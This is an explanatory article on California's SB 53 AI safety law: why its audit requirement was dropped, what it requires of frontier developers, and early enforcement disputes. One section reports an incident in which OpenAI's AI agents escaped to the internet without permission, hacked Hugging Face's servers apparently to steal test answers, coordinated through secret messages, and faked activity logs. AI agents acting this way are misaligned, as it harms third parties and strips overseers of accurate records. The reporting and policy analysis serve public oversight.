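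Smaller provisions of SB 53 could still help outside testers. Developers must publish a way to contact them, which a researcher could use to report a flaw. Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. But most of the incidents that the law defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the exception is a model that deceives its own developer. The graduate student's discovery about nerve agents would not count unless somebody used it to cause a disaster, and reporting it would not protect her account.

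Under the third provision, giving someone access to a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the company does not have to publish a transparency report first. This removes a possible excuse for refusing evaluators, but the company still decides whom to admit.

Researchers therefore depend largely on companies' own policies. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained ambiguous. OpenAI also invites good-faith hackers to report vulnerabilities, but this invitation is mainly about the security of its users and technology, so it may not cover a model that gives dangerous advice.

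HackerOne, a company that runs programs paying outsiders to find bugs, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it is meant to give people who study AI safety and other unintended behavior the kind of protection that security researchers have. The safe harbor is a set of promises that each company can choose to adopt. Anyone who tests the model of a company that hasn't adopted them is still bound by that company's terms of service.

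## Why did SB 53 pass without an audit requirement?

SB 53 contained an audit requirement for about seven weeks in 2025. The Assembly's privacy committee added it in July, and legislators had removed it by September 5, so neither the full Assembly nor the full Senate voted on it. The committee explained at length why it wanted audits, but Senator Scott Wiener's office would not say who asked for the later changes.

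### The bill before the audits

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill was then about protecting whistleblowers and planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and startups. The working group had not yet published its final report, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of safety testing.

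On July 8, three weeks after the report appeared, Wiener added testing rules to SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, sets out the new text. The rules applied to any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to publish and carry out a "safety and security protocol", which later became the frontier AI framework, and publish a transparency report with each new model. It could choose its own tests but had to publish the results.

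If a contractor had assessed the model, one clause required the developer to disclose "the time and extent of predeployment access" and whether the contractor was independent. The developer also had to describe any limits it had placed on the assessment or on what the contractor could tell the public or government officials.

This is close to the disclosures the working group had recommended. The main difference is that the bill covered independence instead of payment. Independence is a matter of judgment rather than a simple fact like payment, and the bill did not define it, so a company might have described a firm it paid as independent.

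The clause used the term "third parties" for these evaluators, but it covered only those with a contract with the developer, whom the working group would have called second parties. It did not cover an academic who tested the public version of a model without a contract. The clause was still useful because readers have the most reason to question a contractor's independence.

The July text also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside assessors, or the assessors' staff, from warning the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. The whistleblower rules counted contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk as employees, so developers could not retaliate against them for such a warning.

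Wiener did not include audits in this draft. The bill's three sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In a letter supporting the bill, Secure AI Project and its allies listed four of the working group's recommendations that the bill would carry out: disclosing risks and safeguards, disclosing pre-release tests, reporting incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. They quoted the working group on the value of disclosing outside evaluations but did not ask for a law requiring such evaluations.

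Wiener's July 8 draft already left third-party evaluations out of the Legislature's findings, so the omission did not result from the bargaining in September. The committee that added audits to the bill a week later did not restore them to the findings.

### What the audits would have checked

On July 16 the privacy committee, chaired by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, approved the bill without a dissenting vote. Wiener had agreed to several amendments, including one that required annual audits from January 1, 2030. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the technology industry had renewed its objections to the bill.

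Each large developer would have had to hire an "independent third-party auditor" to determine whether it had substantially complied with its own protocol during the past year, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear for the auditor to tell. The check for clarity matters because companies write their own protocols and could make them too vague for anyone to show a violation.

The auditor could see everything the developer had produced to comply with the law, plus any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit team needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of AI models. An auditor who broke the rules, for example by knowingly leaving out an important fact, could be fined up to $10,000, which is unlikely to worry a large accounting firm.

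The public would have learned very little from these audits. The developer would have kept the full report and the auditor sent the attorney general a "high-level summary" that was exempt from public records requests. The attorney general would then have published an annual report that combined the information and removed companies' names, so readers might have learned that a developer had ignored its safety protocol, but not which one.

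SB 1047's audits would have been stronger than those in SB 53's audit clause. They would have started in 2026 and checked compliance with the law as well as with the developer's protocol. Developers would have had to publish redacted audit reports. The state would also have written binding rules on auditors' independence, whereas SB 53's clause did not define independence or require anyone to write such rules. Under both bills, the developer would have chosen and paid the auditor.

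The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the audits by comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It quoted the working group's case for third-party evaluation at length and said the amendment implemented that recommendation. But the group argued mainly for testing models, which a compliance auditor does not have to do.

The committee also overstated what the group had said about the oil industry. The committee said the group had noted that earlier independent audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis. In the passage the committee quoted, the group said only that third-party assessment could have helped policymakers make more thoughtful decisions.

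The committee also argued that few qualified AI auditors existed and that companies had little reason to pay for audits no law required. A legal duty would create the demand, and the delay until 2030 would give auditors time to meet it. The committee hoped these auditors would also evaluate whether developers used appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risks. But the amendment didn't require them to, so a company with a clear but weak protocol would have passed.

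### How the clauses disappeared

The bill went next to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills would cost the state. On August 20 the committee put SB 53 on its suspense file, a list of bills that it considers together near the end of the session. It discusses these bills in secret, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. The committee approved an amended version of SB 53 by 11 votes to 1 on August 29. The new text appeared on September 2, and the Assembly amended the bill again on the floor on September 5.

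The audit requirement may have been removed in the first of these two rounds. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the September 2 text, repeats five of the privacy committee's six main July amendments almost word for word but omits the sixth, the audit requirement. This suggests that the Appropriations Committee removed it, in which case the committee made the decision in a closed process. A later analysis with the same title, covering the September 5 text, lists the removal among "recent amendments", but that list also includes the rise in the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which had already happened by September 2.

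Cost to the state was probably not the reason, even though that committee reviews bills for their cost. Developers would have paid for the audits. The Department of Justice estimated it would need about $2 million a year to review incident reports, investigate and enforce the law.

The clause on outside evaluators also became narrower. The enacted law requires a large developer to summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing catastrophic risks. An earlier version would also have required the developer to disclose how much time and access the evaluators had, whether they were independent and what they could reveal.

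If a developer paid a contractor to test a model, gave it five days with the public version, and forbade it to discuss the results, the July text would have required the developer to publish most of this. Under the enacted law, the developer could truthfully write that an outside firm had tested the model for biological risks before its release, and readers could not tell how little the test was worth. The enacted wording does have one advantage. It is not limited to evaluators with a contract, so it might also cover unpaid academics.

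The July ban on silencing outside assessors also disappeared. It is missing from the summary of the final bill in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The same analysis explains that the amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, so those rules don't protect outside testers and auditors. In the example above, SB 53 therefore neither stops the developer from silencing the contractor nor requires it to tell anyone that it has done so.

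The September changes were so large that the privacy committee had to hear the bill again on September 11. Wiener went through the amendments, including the new revenue threshold, the lower penalties and the removal of the attorney general's power to revise the law's scope. Neither he nor any other speaker mentioned the audits, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had insisted on the audits in July, praised the whistleblower rules and CalCompute. The audits may have gone unmentioned partly because each witness had only two minutes and the session was about to end.

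The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. The Assembly passed it the next day, 59 to 7, and the Senate accepted the changes on September 13, 29 to 8. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### The veto and the report compared with the law

If Newsom's veto message and the working group's report determined what SB 53 contains, the law should avoid what they criticized and include what they favored. The table compares their positions with the law's provisions.

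| Issue | Veto message (2024) | Working group report (2025) | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by training compute | Objected to choosing models by size and cost | Best used, if at all, as a first filter | Applies above 10^26 operations |
| Coverage by company size | Not mentioned | Cautioned against general measures such as revenue | Full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
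| Smaller models | May be as dangerous as large ones | Small companies can build risky models | Mostly outside the law |
| Keeping up with technology | Essential | Officials should be able to change thresholds and measures | State recommends changes each year; only the Legislature can make them |
| Safety plans | "Must be adopted" | Developers should disclose risks and safeguards | Large developers must publish and follow a plan |
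| Penalties | Should be clear and enforceable | Left to lawmakers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Outside testing of models | Not mentioned | "Essential", but no call for a legal duty | Optional; large developers disclose its extent |
| Terms of outside tests | Not mentioned | Disclose time, access, payment and restrictions | No specific disclosure |
| Compliance audits | Not mentioned | Favored verification in principle | None |
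| Safe harbor for researchers | Not mentioned | Recommended | None |
| Incident reports | Not mentioned | Required of developers, open to users | Required of developers, open to the public |

SB 53 follows the report fairly closely on disclosure and incident reporting. It takes an approach to coverage that both the report and Newsom's veto message had criticized. It also does much less on outside checks than the report favored, although the veto message had not objected to such checks.

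The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies pointed out the problem with coverage in letters to Wiener, quoting Newsom's warning about small models and the working group's view that general thresholds based on the developer are "generally undesirable". The working group reasoned that such thresholds can miss small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek, and include huge companies that are only experimenting with AI.

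SB 53 avoids the second problem because it considers a company's revenue only if the company has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The first problem remains. A startup with $50 million in revenue might spend $150 million training a model using more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have applied in full to that startup. SB 53 requires it to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, but doesn't require it to publish a safety plan or the results of any risk assessment.

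Newsom vetoed a bill partly because it covered too few developers, then signed one that places its main duties on even fewer. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that these duties would apply to: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Newsom may have cared less about which developers a law covered than about how much it required of them. A law that mainly requires disclosure does less harm if it covers the wrong companies than one that can stop a model's release. Newsom did not offer this explanation himself.

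The bill also became less adaptable over the summer. The July version would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, though not to include poorly funded companies or those far behind the frontier. The final version only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes. Newsom had called adaptability critical, so this revision is hard to explain as an effort to satisfy him, and it shows that legislators were also listening to other people.

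### A shortage of auditors

The privacy committee worried that there were too few auditors. Commenters on the working group's draft had called the auditing field immature, and the committee quoted them before deciding to delay the audit requirement until 2030.

This explains why the audits were delayed much better than why they were removed. Legislators who thought 2030 was too early could have chosen a later date or let a state agency postpone the audits. They might have left audits out because nobody in 2025 could know what frontier models or AI auditors would look like five years later, and a future Legislature could always add the requirement. That would be a respectable reason, but it appears in none of the September analyses.

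Removing the requirement also made the shortage of auditors harder to fix. If the committee was right that companies would not pay for audits without a law, lawmakers who wait for enough auditors before requiring audits could wait a long time.

### The report's advice

In the working group's report, Newsom's advisers called outside assessment essential but did not ask for a law to require it, which made it easier to drop the audits without openly contradicting them.

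Supporters of the final version could claim to be following the report. Adam Billen of Encode told the committee in September that the latest amendments "more closely align with the working group's recommendations". He had a point about some of them, such as the one giving smaller frontier developers a few duties. The July amendments had exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue altogether. But his claim is wrong about outside evaluation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the audits had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

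Anthropic, the only major developer to support the bill publicly, wrote that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. An audit is not a technical mandate, since it does not tell a company how to build or test its models. In 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had described some way of checking on companies as part of the core of SB 1047. In 2025, the company pointed to fines for developers that broke their commitments. Fines can deter violations only if someone discovers them, and audits would have been a regular way to do that.

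### Pressure from Washington

Federal politics probably influenced the bill's tone more than the fate of the audits. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in June 2025, and the Public Press reported that the Trump administration threatened in July to punish states that passed them. Either could have affected a disclosure law as much as an audit law, so removing the audits would have given California little protection.

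SB 53 already deferred to federal law before legislators removed the audit requirement. Under the July text, the bill would not apply where federal law overrode it or where the bill strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract.

Wiener and Newsom both presented the law as a model for the country. At the September hearing, Wiener said he would prefer a single federal rule but wasn't holding his breath, because Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law. Newsom wrote in his signing message, quoted by the Public Press, that California was "pressing the federal government to act on national standards". Hoping that others would copy the law may have led them to prefer a modest one, but this is a guess about their motives, and neither man linked that hope to audits.

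### Industry and the governor

There is more evidence that removing the audit requirement was a concession to the bill's opponents. The privacy committee's September analysis says that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and the first change it lists is the removal of the audits. This is the only official explanation, and it does not identify the opponents or say what they disliked about audits.

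The published letters from the Chamber of Commerce and its allies are also little help in explaining why the audit requirement was dropped. They wrote one on July 12, four days before the privacy committee added the requirement, and another in September, after it had been removed. The analyses quote no letter from the weeks in between.

The July letter shows how much influence the industry had on the rest of the bill. The coalition wanted developers to rely on existing model cards, with only "a high-level summary of evaluations and the involvement of third-party assessments". The enacted law still requires a transparency report, but a company may publish it as part of a model card, and legislators reduced the required disclosures about tests and outside evaluators to summaries. The coalition also objected to counting contractors as employees under the whistleblower rules. It suggested a new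 term covering both groups, but legislators went further and removed contractors' protection. They also removed the attorney general's power to redefine "large developer", which the coalition had complained about.

The close match in wording makes it likely that industry pressure weakened the clause on outside evaluators. It is weaker evidence about why the bill has no audit requirement, because the letter did not discuss audits. Still, companies that objected to describing their evaluators probably opposed being audited too.

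The coalition did not get everything it wanted. Legislators rejected its request for a 60-day period in which companies could fix violations without penalty, and they kept the size thresholds. The Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the changes but continued to oppose the bill unless he amended it further. If Wiener gave up the audits to win their support, he did not get it.

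Wiener may have gained something more valuable from the governor. In late August he was negotiating with technology companies while trying to win over Newsom, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). He told the September hearing that he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration" on the amendments. Billen described the last round of amendments as the result of negotiations with both the companies and the administration.

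Wiener had good reason to involve Newsom's staff early. A year before, he had complained that the governor raised his objections to SB 1047 only after it was too late to amend the bill. Newsom vetoed that bill after 165 companies and organizations opposed it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Wiener could reasonably expect strong industry opposition to make another veto more likely, even if Newsom had no objection to audits. Before the signing, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that OpenAI had even less ground to complain that regulation stifled innovation, because the new bill required no audits and applied only to the largest companies.

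None of this shows that Newsom's office asked for the audit requirement to be removed. Newsom had not criticized the audits in his veto message, and he did not mention them in the part of his signing message that the Public Press quotes. A member of his staff could have raised the matter privately, or Wiener could have dropped the audits on his own because he feared another veto.

Wiener and his staff have not explained why SB 53 passed without an audit requirement. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. He said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and Wiener had talked to TechNet. When the newspaper asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's staff replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these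 questions." Wiener said in mid-September that he could not recall many of the details, and the newspaper reported in November that he still could not.

The most plausible explanation is that the audits were easy to give up. The committee, not Wiener, had proposed them, and the sponsors' letter had not asked for them. No company would have had to hire an auditor before 2030, so supporters lost nothing in the short term by dropping the requirement. Companies still had a reason to object to it, because once it was law, a later Legislature could make it stricter or make it take effect sooner. This explanation fits what is known about the negotiations, but no participant has confirmed it.

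## What does SB 53 make developers do about testing?

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a developer for breaking its plan or misleading people about it. The law sets no test that a model must pass, and it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check its test results. It took effect in January 2026, and by early February a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it.

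### Who has which duties

SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other later modifications toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a database copy of the enacted text. A company can therefore become a frontier developer by further training a model that was initially below the threshold.

The law counts a frontier developer as "large" if the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates stops a rich company from escaping the fuller duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, a startup that grew from $300 million in 2025 to $3 billion in 2026 would owe those duties only from January 2027.

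| Subject | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Must publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Must send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incidents | Must report within 15 days | Must report within 15 days |
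| False statements | May not mislead about catastrophic risk | May not mislead about catastrophic risk or its own compliance |
| Whistleblowers | May not retaliate | May not retaliate, and must offer an anonymous channel |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row makes the requirements in the middle column much weaker. A smaller developer that concealed a critical incident would violate SB 53 but owe no fine under it. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue, and SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place.

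The duties to assess risk cover only "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack by an autonomous agent could therefore count, but one that a criminal planned with a chatbot and approved at every step probably would not, however much damage it did.

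### The frontier AI framework

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the codified text of the law's central section, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. A large developer must describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies in response, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how it protects model weights from theft, responds to serious incidents, and manages the risk that a model used internally might get around oversight.

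Another of the ten subjects is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. The developer must describe how it "approaches" this, but the law sets no minimum. According to the California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis, the bill requires developers to disclose "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks but sets no particular standards. On that reading, a company could probably comply by writing that it does not use outside evaluators.

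In SB 53's findings, the Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes reporting mandatory but lets each company choose its own thresholds and tests, which fits poorly with those findings. One developer might treat a model as dangerous when it gives a novice useful advice about pathogens, and another only when it helps a trained biologist. A reader who compared their frameworks could see the difference but not easily tell which company's models were safer.

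A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Companies can otherwise edit a framework online without telling anyone. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of frontier developers' safety frameworks, sets out to measure this practice. SB 53 does not define a material change or a good justification, so a company could presumably give competition as its reason for dropping a test.

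### What the public and the state learn

A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every developer must state basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow its framework.

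Because the law requires summaries, a developer can leave out the number of attempts, the exact version of the model and the other details that explained much of the confusion over o3's mathematics scores. Each developer also sets the criteria, in its own framework, for when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. This gives developers some of the discretion that Bommasani and colleagues warned about in discussing New York's hiring law.

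A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself, and keep the full version for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general a specific right to demand the full version, so the state would have to use its general powers of investigation to see what a company had removed.

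A developer does not have to publish a transparency report until it gives a model to someone else to use, so it could use a powerful model internally for months without telling the public anything about it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight.

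A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of these models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. SB 53 does not specify what the summary must contain, though Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues recommend that such reports cover the model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards and the company's governance. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, and the office does not have to publish even an anonymized digest of them.

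### Incidents and whistleblowers

Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The report can be short, with the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the office.

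SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on the investigation, and pass the reports to officers and directors quarterly. If an employee shows in court that the warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

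These whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments that narrowed them. The criticism is fair for an engineer on another team who learns that the company skipped a test, because that engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It matters less for the people who run the tests, who are the most likely to know that a result is missing or misleading, because the new rules protect them.

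### How a company's promise becomes binding

In a July 2025 press release on the California State Senate website, Senator Wiener said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning large developers' promises to test their models and adopt safety protocols. That is only partly accurate, because the law holds a company to its current framework, which the company writes itself, and not to what it promised the White House in 2023.

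Suppose one developer's framework promises an outside group three weeks to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, while another's says only that it consults outside experts "where appropriate". Both are behind schedule on a release. The first developer gives its testers one week, which breaks its framework and exposes it to a fine. The second skips outside testing altogether and probably hasn't committed a violation, even though its model received less scrutiny.

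The first company could have avoided the problem by amending its framework before the release, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. So under SB 53, a company is better off promising little or lowering its promises in time. The audit clause that legislators removed would have helped a little, because auditors would have had to point out unclear promises.

There are some pressures in the other direction. A framework has to address thresholds and safeguards, and journalists and researchers will notice if it covers much less than a competitor's. Several companies had also published fairly detailed frameworks before the law existed, and cutting them back would look bad. But these pressures are reputational, and they already existed when the frameworks were voluntary.

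The ban on misleading statements constrains developers more reliably, because it applies even if a developer's framework is vague. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or its compliance with its framework. A company whose framework promised almost nothing would still break the law if it announced that outside experts had found its model safe when they had tested it for only two days and reached no conclusion.

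SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement has to meet both conditions. An executive who sincerely believed a safety claim but had ignored test results that contradicted it might have acted in good faith without being reasonable. The exception makes sense because tests in this field are unreliable. A developer that honestly reports a reassuring result should not be fined if a better test later proves it wrong. Without the exception, companies would have good reason to say as little as possible.

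The exception covers only statements, so SB 53 does not excuse a company for breaking its framework in good faith. A developer that sincerely misunderstood its own framework could still owe a penalty, though a court could consider the mistake when judging how severe the violation was.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a company that skipped the same promised test on three models would owe up to $1 million or $3 million. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 allows a fine even if the violation caused no harm or imminent threat.

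### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a model in this category might be able to facilitate significant cyber harm, especially if people automated it or used it at scale.

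The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that this rating triggered another part of the framework. For models with high cybersecurity risk, the framework required safeguards against misalignment, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

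OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The model's safety report said the company needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

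Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel at Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous, though he was not neutral because Encode had sponsored SB 53. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model rather than in the same week.

If the attorney general accused OpenAI of misstating its compliance, the company could invoke the good-faith exception by arguing that it had reasonably believed its own reading of the framework. If the charge was that OpenAI had broken the framework, a court would have to decide what the framework required. SB 53 does not settle whether a company should get the benefit of the doubt when the framework it wrote is unclear. If courts give companies the benefit of the doubt, developers will have a good reason to write unclear frameworks.

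OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about the model's autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it used substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including an internal safety advisory group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to want more than the company's own opinion, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods. An outside evaluator could have tested the model's autonomy, and a compliance auditor could have compared the release with the framework, but SB 53 required neither.

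The Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it, and be honest about it, and can change the plan when necessary.

The complaint does show the law being useful, because the Midas Project could compare two public documents and point to a specific rule. Before 2026, it could have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise, but OpenAI would not have owed a fine.

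### The Hugging Face incident

A more serious event that summer exposed a gap in the incident rules. During an internal cybersecurity test in June and July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet without permission. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left one another secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. Some agents faked parts of their activity logs.

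OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Snow's conclusion fits most of the law's definition. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Loss of control over a frontier model is reportable under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury.

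The category for models that deceive their developer comes closer to applying, since faking logs subverts a company's monitoring. But that category excludes behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it, and the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability rather than their willingness to deceive the company, so the exclusion may not have applied. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk materially increased, because it decides whether to file a report.

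The incident also shows how outside investigators work when a company sets the terms. OpenAI let two AI research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

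METR and Redwood published these restrictions, so readers could judge how much to rely on the report. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to invite either group or to disclose the restrictions. Calvin thought the researchers had done a good job, but said their report barely touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures".

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. An auditor hired under that bill could at least have asked what OpenAI did after the irregular activity in May. But audits were annual, so the audit might have come only after the attack and might not have prevented it. The requirement would still have made it harder for OpenAI to keep questions about its own conduct out of a later review.

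### What has the Attorney General done?

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident in August 2026. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 29 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He also said he was "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

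A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that OpenAI broke SB 53 or any other law. The California Department of Justice described the investigation broadly, as covering incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models. It said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws.

The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the attack fell outside both the existing disclosure rules and the existing enforcement rules. The state told the Assembly the same about the duty to report incidents. The claim about enforcement is less clear, because a large developer must follow its framework whether or not an incident is reportable, and the framework must cover internal use, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI had promised to monitor its agents in a certain way and failed to, that could itself be a violation. Whether this happened depends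 on the wording of its framework and on internal records, which the subpoena may help Bonta obtain.

Compliance more generally is hard to assess. At the August hearing, more than seven months after the law took effect, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", though she did not accuse a particular company. Her committee had wanted audits, but SB 53 gives nobody the job of regularly checking whether companies follow their frameworks.

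### The first official reports

SB 53 requires three annual reports starting January 1, 2027. By that date, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. From that date, the Office of Emergency Services must report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on the warnings received from protected employees. These two reports go to the Legislature and the governor in anonymous, aggregated form.

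The incident report may contain very little. If the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, the report could list only one incident or none, and readers could wrongly conclude that 2026 was uneventful. The office may also have to omit details to avoid identifying a company, since there are so few large developers.

The Department of Technology's recommendations could be more useful, because the department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which companies and models the law covers. Such verification would reduce the problem that researchers found with New York's hiring law. The department does not have to recommend anything about testing or outside evaluators.

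### A first step, or self-assessment written into law?

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), who helped shape the idea behind SB 53, give the fullest defense of the law in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They argue that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may expose society to serious harm. In their view, SB 53 offers a way out because it produces evidence for later laws. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims.

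Singer and Cuéllar worked on both this report and the working group's. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, and another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports. These ties don't make their argument wrong, but they mean it isn't an independent assessment of the law.

The first half of the argument is persuasive. A test for dangerous hacking ability written into California law in 2025 might well have been obsolete a year later, and developers can change their frameworks much faster than legislators can change a statute. The law has had influence elsewhere. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with New York's and Illinois's, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

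SB 53 provides little outside checking of what companies report. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that companies have written and reviews the incidents that the companies decide are reportable. SB 53 gives it no right to test a model or inspect the records behind a summary. The attorney general can investigate, but first needs a reason to suspect a particular company.

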